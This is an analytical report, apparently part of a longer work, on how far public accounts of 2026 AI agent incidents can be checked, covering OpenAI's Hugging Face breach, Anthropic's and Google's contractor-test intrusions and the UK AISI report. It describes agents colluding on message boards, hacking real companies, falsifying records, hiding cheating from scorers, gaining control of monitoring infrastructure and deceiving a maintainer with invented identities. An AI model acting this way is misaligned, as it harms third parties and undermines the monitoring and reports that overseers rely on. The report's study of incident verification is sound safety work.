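The run was both a test by Trajectory and an external deployment by Google. Trajectory was running the agents to measure their behaviour. It was also an outside organisation using Argon through Google's API, the connection Google provides for customers' software. Google had launched Argon on 13 October, according to Geekweek. California's law would probably treat Argon as deployed too, because one customer's evaluation wouldn't undo a launch to other customers.

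The API's safeguards were on during the incident, and they didn't stop the agents from attempting an SQL injection or posing as Epoch's staff. The incident is therefore more direct evidence about the product than it would be if the safeguards had been off. If Google said only that the incident was a test, people might assume that Trajectory had switched the safeguards off, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack.

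If Epoch called the incident a deployment without saying more, people might assume that an ordinary customer's agent had gone wrong on a routine job. Few businesses would ask an agent for answers that don't exist and forbid it to give up, though a customer could set an impossible task by accident, such as finding an invoice that a supplier never sent.

Trajectory admitted that it had experimented without Epoch's consent and had relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese news report. Trajectory now advises other researchers who study such misbehaviour to use fully isolated sandboxes, even if the model is public and the test is unrelated to hacking.

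Google could probably check whether the model was Argon. A company that sells access to a model normally records which account sent each request, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring and account enforcement after launch. According to Punto Informatico, Google knows about the incident, but it is unclear whether the company has improved its safeguards.

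This incident should be easier to check than one in a developer's own test, because three organisations hold the evidence. Epoch has the requests, Trajectory has the transcripts and Google should have the account records. If the times and volumes matched in all three sets of records, it would be hard for any one organisation to have invented its part. When a developer runs the test itself, it has both the transcripts and the account records, so the victim's logs are the only outside check.

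### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it described as Chinese and state-sponsored, had used its model Claude for a hacking and espionage campaign. This was misuse of a released product, not a test by a developer or contractor. The public knows about Claude's part mainly because Anthropic examined its own account records and published its conclusions.

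The Blaze reported that the attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Someone who read only those conversations might have classified the campaign as a test. Instructions alone can mislead because the operator who wrote them may be lying. Account records can help expose the lie because they show the developer everything a customer has done, whereas each victim could see only the attack on its own network.

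Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing very little that anyone else could check. Its report named no victims and left out the network addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that security companies often publish so that other organisations can search their own logs for the same intruder. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public. Anthropic may have been justified in withholding details, since they can identify victims or teach attackers how to avoid detection next time, but a reader who has only the report still has little way to check its account.

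Publishing the traces would have answered only part of the criticism. Victims could have used them to confirm that the same intruder had attacked them, but not that Claude had written the commands. To confirm that, an outsider would have to compare the times of Claude's commands in Anthropic's records with the times of the intruder's actions in at least one victim's logs, and both Anthropic and the victim would have to give the outsider access.

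## What did OpenAI say about the Hugging Face attack, and how much of it was checked?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' transcripts, which Anthropic had not done after the espionage campaign. OpenAI had a large part in setting the terms of the researchers' work. It also published several versions of its account between 21 July and 26 August 2026. The later versions mostly added detail, but some of that detail changes how the first statement reads.

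### 16 to 21 July: an attacker with no name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in to part of the company's live systems by "an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's login credentials.

Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Willison (2026) quotes the company as suspecting a "security-research harness" (another term for scaffolding), with the language model "still not known". According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company couldn't tell whether the model was hosted by a developer or had public weights. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. The guess about security research was close, but the attack on Perplexity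 showed that criminals use security-research software too.

OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity on the company's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This match is the best evidence of who ran the agents, because the two companies gathered their evidence separately.

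When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, it said its models had been working on ExploitGym in an internal evaluation. In this benchmark, an agent must use a known flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI identified GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the attack a security incident "during evaluation of our models".

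In its statement, OpenAI at least partly answered each of the five questions about model, configuration, operator, purpose and reach. Its claim that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally is easy to misread. The claim is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side.

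### 28 and 29 July: from "pre-release" to "never intended for public release"

Many people in the industry wanted more information than OpenAI's first statement gave. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Four days later Hugging Face published a detailed 23-page timeline, while OpenAI's update that day consisted of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026).

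On 21 July, OpenAI had called the main model a "pre-release model". In the first bullet, it now called the model "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because "pre-release" can simply mean that a model isn't out yet. But most readers would take a pre-release model to be a coming product, which the new description rules out. Whether the new description is accurate depends on what OpenAI intended.

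OpenAI also said on 28 July that it had deactivated the model and encrypted its weights. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, but that on 29 July, the day after that statement, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family.

OpenAI also disclosed in the update that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the attack on Hugging Face, and into "a few accounts" during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

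The next day OpenAI added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of the attack, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI said CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, so CrowdStrike's work isn't independent verification.

### 26 August: the warnings before the attack

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, together with a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between them they describe a series of warning signs that the July statements had left out:

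- **May:** Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the internal service that supplied software packages. On 13 May one of them used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. At about this time, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
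- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

A new message board appeared the day after the restart, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In its first statement, OpenAI said the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", but did not mention that agents had taken over part of that environment more than three weeks before the announcement.

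OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of this. OpenAI also judges the lapse slightly differently in its two documents, writing in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in its post that they "should have".

The July attack came from an evaluation, but similar behaviour had already appeared in training runs in May. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Fixing only the tests would therefore leave part of the cause in place.

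The reports also revised OpenAI's account of the models' motive. In July OpenAI said the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. Keeping the answer key off the internet therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

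After the Hugging Face attack, between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, an internal one that doesn't appear in the account of the earlier attack, regained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI says that this model was not meant for release but came from the same family as Astra, its next product, with different post-training. OpenAI's assurance of 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face is still accurate, but it doesn't cover the attack on OpenAI itself, which involved this close relative of Astra.

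### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July but spent six, over three visits. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

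On 29 July, they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

| Agreed question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they internally deployed or only tested? Were any not meant for production? | About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stated that the research model was not meant for production. |
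| What instructions did the agents have? | All or nearly all began with ExploitGym tasks, which told them to use one particular flaw. Other agents later sent them requests. |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on 8 July, found working credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July. Many stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. |
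| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group to cheat. |
| Did they conceal what they did? | Yes, mostly from the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets. |
| Did they work together? | Yes. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. |
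| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes. Many tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. |

OpenAI's figures support the last answer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That doesn't excuse the agents, because their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw.

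The 5% share matters because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. It amounts to about 35 of the 700 agents. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The split between Sol and the research model depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show that Sol is 19 times less likely to attack. Sol seems to have made up nearer 10% of the agents that found the message board. If so, Sol agents that found it were less likely than the others to join the attack.

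METR's first answer addresses whether the models were internally deployed or only tested, but it lacks the information this case most needs. METR repeats OpenAI's statement that the research model was not intended for production, then notes that OpenAI had removed some context about how the model "was trained and used". OpenAI's own report says that a small number of staff used the model for "internal research". That could mean that they were studying the model or that they were using it to help with their research. Under the definitions used here, only the second would be internal use.

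### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

A developer could mislead investigators by leaving out the worst transcripts. METR could test for this because OpenAI had also given it the contents of the main message board. An agent must have written each message, either directly or through a program it had started. So if the set of transcripts was complete, METR should be able to pick any message and find the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

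The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, failed a check for completeness. METR drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to their source. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that METR had been working with roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

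OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. Some were already in the first set, so METR had about 1,300 transcripts in all.

This time METR took 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out fragments of files. It traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote them and another six only to an agent in its set. It couldn't trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages. If they had written only 95%, a random sample of 100 would have included 99 or more of their messages less than 4% of the time. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR estimated that it could read a little over 90% of the activity.

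The check is good evidence that OpenAI didn't hold back a large group of transcripts from the final set. It is weaker on three other points:

- **Agents that never posted.** The sample came from the message board, so an agent that only read messages, or used another channel, could be missing without affecting the result. METR's searches suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the messages.
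- **Records missing from both sets.** OpenAI supplied the messages as well as the transcripts. Had it deleted an agent from both, there would have been no message left to trace. But other agents' replies would still have referred to the missing one, so a large deletion would have been hard to hide. METR noticed no evidence of redaction in the transcripts.
- **Tampering by the agents.** Agents had administrator control of the system holding the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

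In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts could both be right only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Whether they differ matters to anyone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring.

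### What the investigators couldn't examine

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The end date has some outside support, since Hugging Face also reports that it shut the agents out on 13 July. The start date is harder to defend because it excludes the training runs in May, when agents first exchanged messages and first tried other people's Hugging Face credentials. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July.

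The agreement also excluded several subjects from METR's review. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how far the break-in reached or how well the safeguards worked. It also did not review OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

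The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They therefore could not give it the same task with the normal safeguards on, or see how it behaved on ordinary work. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore see roughly where important information is missing, such as details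 of how OpenAI used the research model.

The most awkward limit was that three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, when many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

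Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. The investigators checked samples by hand, so the broad findings, such as hundreds of agents working together, are fairly reliable, but exact percentages and judgements about motive are less reliable.

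### How each of OpenAI's claims stands

| OpenAI's claim | Who checked it | What they found | What rests on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its agents carried out the attack | Hugging Face and METR | Credentials and a server name matched Hugging Face's records, and the transcripts show the attack | Very little |
| It was an evaluation | METR, with some support from Hugging Face | All or nearly all of the agents began with ExploitGym tasks | That OpenAI did not also use the runs for training |
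| The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol took part | METR | A split of about 95% to 5%, with a small share from other models possible | That OpenAI attached the right model's name to each transcript |
| The main model was never meant for release | Nobody outside OpenAI | METR repeated OpenAI's statement | The intention, and how staff used the model |
| Safeguards were reduced | METR, in part | The hacking filters were off for Sol, which still had its ordinary training | The research model's exact settings |
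| Production safeguards would have caught it | Nobody outside OpenAI | METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many actions, but testing this was out of scope | The experiments and their results |

Evidence from Hugging Face, the victim, supports the claim that this was an evaluation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reports matching some of the recovered actions to "evaluation submissions". Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, so OpenAI didn't select them. But neither those logs nor the transcripts show whether OpenAI also used the scores for training.

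OpenAI's claim that the research model was "never meant for release" is the weakest of its claims about what happened. An outsider could check it against documents written before the attack, such as a release plan or the request for computing time, but METR doesn't report seeing any. Even if the claim is true, the model could still have influenced products, because a developer can use one model to produce training data for another. METR had no mandate to find out whether this would have happened. OpenAI says that it also stopped work on "derivative models" on 25 July, so it had already begun building other models from the research model, and the claim doesn't cover what it planned to do with those.

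The last claim matters most to customers, and OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence for it. It says the filters on its standard products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. It also says models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and scaffolding of its products. Finally, it says a second model that reviews risky actions, which it offers to users of its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the transcripts it was tried on.

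These measures would quite plausibly have prevented the attack in an ordinary product, and METR's guess about the filters supports this. But OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents are running. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. That might still have been enough, because a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

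Staff can also let a flagged action continue, as those on call did on 27 June when OpenAI's monitoring flagged an ExploitGym run. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same case it had used to improve it, and the system could do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

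### Should METR have accepted the terms?

One objection is that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation. In many countries, air-crash investigators have legal powers to secure wreckage and records, and the airline doesn't black out parts of their report or choose which dates they can examine. METR had no such powers, so if OpenAI had refused to hand over a transcript, METR could only have reported the refusal publicly, in a statement OpenAI had a chance to review.

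METR says it depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in after a serious incident. It admits that these considerations influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Any softening probably favored OpenAI. The report still contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, including the falsified records and the different motive.

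The terms also gave METR more leverage than they appear to, because a company that has announced an outside investigation doesn't want the result to say that most of the evidence was missing. On 3 August METR asked for broader data, but said it would go ahead without them if it could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option. METR then warned in its 7 August draft that it probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. Within a week, OpenAI had confirmed the problem and offered a much fuller set of data.

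That pressure worked only on the agreed questions. METR could show that it lacked transcripts of the July attack because it could count the ones it had against the message board. It had no comparable way to press OpenAI about the May training runs or earlier losses of control like those California later alleged in its lawsuit.

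## Who can say what happened when a contractor or a government institute ran the test?

OpenAI held almost all the evidence about the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. When someone other than the developer runs a test, the tester holds part of the evidence.

Suppose the developer of Alder 3 hires a contractor to run the hacking benchmark, and the agent breaks into the haulage company's server. The haulage company still has only its own logs. The contractor built the test environment, so only the contractor's firewall settings and network logs show how the agent got onto the internet. The contractor often has the transcripts too. But the developer has the weights, so it can put the model back in the same situation and see whether it attacks again. The contractor can't do that once its access to the model ends.

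In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had its own transcripts, while OpenAI relied on what Irregular told it.

### Anthropic's three breaches, and a fourth

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic declined to name the hacked companies, so outsiders can't easily ask them for their logs.

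All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the agent did have access.

In one exercise, Irregular's invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Anthropic's later summary adds that the model deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

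Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program and published it under that package's name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the program. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

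In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic presented the stop as a hopeful sign. When it later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

In July Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). On 9 September it partly retracted this, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model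 had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of actions. When the researchers added evidence that the target was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but attacked about as often as before. It gave up its original route for uploading the program only when told outright that the server was on the public internet.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, although the transcript alone had suggested an innocent mistake. Some of the research also examined the model's internal activity, which a contractor normally can't see.

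The same September post revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. According to the company's description, quoted in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abort the task. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It then found a way onto the internet, gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's software fault therefore contributed to the incident, along with Irregular's open connection.

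Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The company says it found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate all four incidents. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI had not generally allowed.

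### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August. Its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in the testing environment and cited Irregular's investigation. It didn't give the test date or name the model, so a reader can't tell whether a model already on sale was responsible.

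In a very short public account, Meta said that its model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The lack of an escape isn't very reassuring, because Irregular's environment was already open to the internet.

Google's case dates from May. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the case only on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one run and used credentials it had found in public repositories in two others. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that the guessed password belonged to a real company with the same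 name as the fictional target.

Google said Gemini had stopped each time it realised that the company was real, and that it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. But before stopping, Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission. Anthropic's experience with its research model also suggests that stopping in a few runs doesn't prove a safeguard is reliable. Google would have to rerun the model to find out whether it stops consistently.

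It is slightly uncertain whether this was purely a test. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, calling Irregular its "training partner", while Xinhua's paraphrase uses "testing partner". "Training" may only be a slip, and every other detail points to an evaluation. But if Google had also used the runs to train Gemini, only its internal records would show it.

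| Case | Date of the test | Disclosure and its trigger | What the developer blamed | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | A misunderstanding with Irregular; later also the models' behaviour | Detailed descriptions, experiments and one transcript |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | 9 September, after staff found transcripts the first search had missed | The open connection and a fault in Anthropic's software | A description |
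| OpenAI | No date given | 4 August, after Irregular told OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment | A short description |
| Meta | No date in ETV Bharat's report | Before 18 September | No cause in that report | A brief statement |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September, after a press report | The model mistook real companies for authorised targets | A statement |

### Irregular's explanation

In November 2026 Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg. He said the "isolation guards" were not set up as intended, and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. The time pressure is plausible, because Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more. But time pressure doesn't explain why nobody noticed the problem between January and July.

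Lahav also said the problem was solved on "the same day where everything happened". The known break-ins took place over several months, so that can only mean the day someone discovered the problem.

The explanations also differ on whether the internet connection was a mistake. OpenAI says the tests were supposed to run without one. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. Irregular says it provided internet access unintentionally in these cases, though it considers controlled access essential for some tests.

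If an engineer at Irregular left a connection open by accident, Irregular bears most of the blame. If Irregular opened it on purpose while Anthropic was telling the model that it had no internet access, each company failed to check what the other was doing. A specification written before the test would help settle which happened, but none of the posts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular includes one.

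Irregular also traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", in which a dishonest employee tries to steal data from the company with the shared name. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The shared name explains Opus 4.7's attacks, but not the malicious program on PyPI or the fourth incident. The open connection is common to all four of Anthropic's incidents.

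### When the tester is a paid contractor

Irregular calls the developers its "customers", and it waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Xinhua's September article refers to that account as an earlier report, so Irregular seems to have published it before Google had confirmed anything. Either Irregular didn't count Google as a relevant customer, or it didn't expect Google to comment. Either way, readers of Irregular's post would not have learned that Google was involved.

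A second witness adds little if it repeats the first or has the same reasons to mislead. Suppose a developer would blame a configuration error 90% of the time when that was the true cause, and 60% of the time when it wasn't. If the chance of a configuration error was 50% beforehand, the developer's statement raises it to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6). A matching statement from an equally reliable witness with separate evidence and motives would raise it to about 69%, but a contractor merely repeating the developer's explanation would leave it at 60%.

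Irregular falls between these cases. It has its own evidence because it built the environment and can check how the connection came to be open. But it shares some of the developers' motives because it depends on them for business and access to unreleased models. OpenAI's account adds little to Irregular's because OpenAI cites Irregular's investigation. Anthropic's is more useful because Anthropic found the break-ins in its own transcripts before it told Irregular.

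Lahav's admission that Irregular configured its tests badly is believable because it makes his company look careless. His explanation is weaker evidence that the models behaved acceptably, because that claim helps his customers. Irregular also argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any specific model, since the real domain was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That may be true of the models' hacking ability, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had recognised as real. Anthropic itself now considers the behaviour misaligned.

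Better corroboration could come from organizations that neither Anthropic nor Irregular pays to run tests. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious program, and the security company whose scanner ran it may have logs of what followed. Their records could confirm when the attack happened and how far it went, but not what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed about internet access.

### The UK institute's August report

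AISI published its account on 4 August, one week after discovering the problem. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, so nobody had to work out how an agent had escaped. The agents could use the internet to fetch tools, but AISI had not told them to stay away from real people and organisations.

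Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The other two actions came from a single Sol run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

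The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. It admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that it had been slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. It also admitted that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. It didn't treat this as a full excuse, because other agents had correct instructions and still broke the rules.

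The developers had to learn what their own models had done from AISI, which ran the test. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, the day before both published. Anthropic said in a statement reported by Axios that it looked forward to working with AISI "to learn more about this incident". On 9 September Anthropic was still planning its own assessment of AISI's transcripts.

AISI is a better witness than a paid contractor because it doesn't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for its income. GitHub also partly corroborated AISI's account by confirming that the agents had violated its terms of service. But AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, so the public can no longer inspect all of the original traces, though GitHub may have kept copies.

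AISI has a stake in how the incident is described. It designed the test and might want to play down its own mistakes, though it says it intends to have METR review the incident. It also depends on developers for access to their unreleased models. Muncaster cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This shows that a government tester can lose access without losing a contract, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its report.

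### "Not the configuration customers get"

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all stressed that the testers ran the models in a form that ordinary customers don't get. In July, Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour.

Anthropic later tested this claim against its three July incidents. It found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, its model for the general public, would have blocked all three. A separate system that checks agents' actions in products such as its coding tool would have blocked two. These results support Anthropic's reply, but only for hacking through the public product, and the company ran the tests itself. Its assessment reports no such results for the January incident and doesn't cover AISI's. AISI's most serious case involved false identities and messages to a maintainer as well as malicious code, so a filter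 built to detect hacking might have missed part of it.

The reply also doesn't apply to every customer. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it is preparing rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, "which likewise runs without cyber safeguards". Such a partner could connect the model to the internet and give it a hacking task, which would come close to what AISI did. Whether it would be as dangerous depends on the partner's own controls.

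Anthropic had switched off filters and monitoring for the tests in its July cases, but the models still had the safety training that customers rely on, and it didn't stop the attacks. Customers therefore depend heavily on filters to catch what the training misses. Filters can miss things too, as Trajectory Labs found when Gemini 4 Argon's agents probed Epoch AI's website with the product's safeguards on.

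Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that the agent could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Fable 5.1, the public product, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so it probably has a similar tendency behind its filters. The models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often they would attack a real company.

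Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because customers don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the attacks themselves, but the company had already seen milder versions of the underlying faults elsewhere. In a business exercise, Fable 5 justified price-fixing after calling it unethical. A hacking filter wouldn't be designed to catch that, so a customer who asked an agent to negotiate with suppliers could still encounter the same fault.

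## Which incidents do not fit either label?

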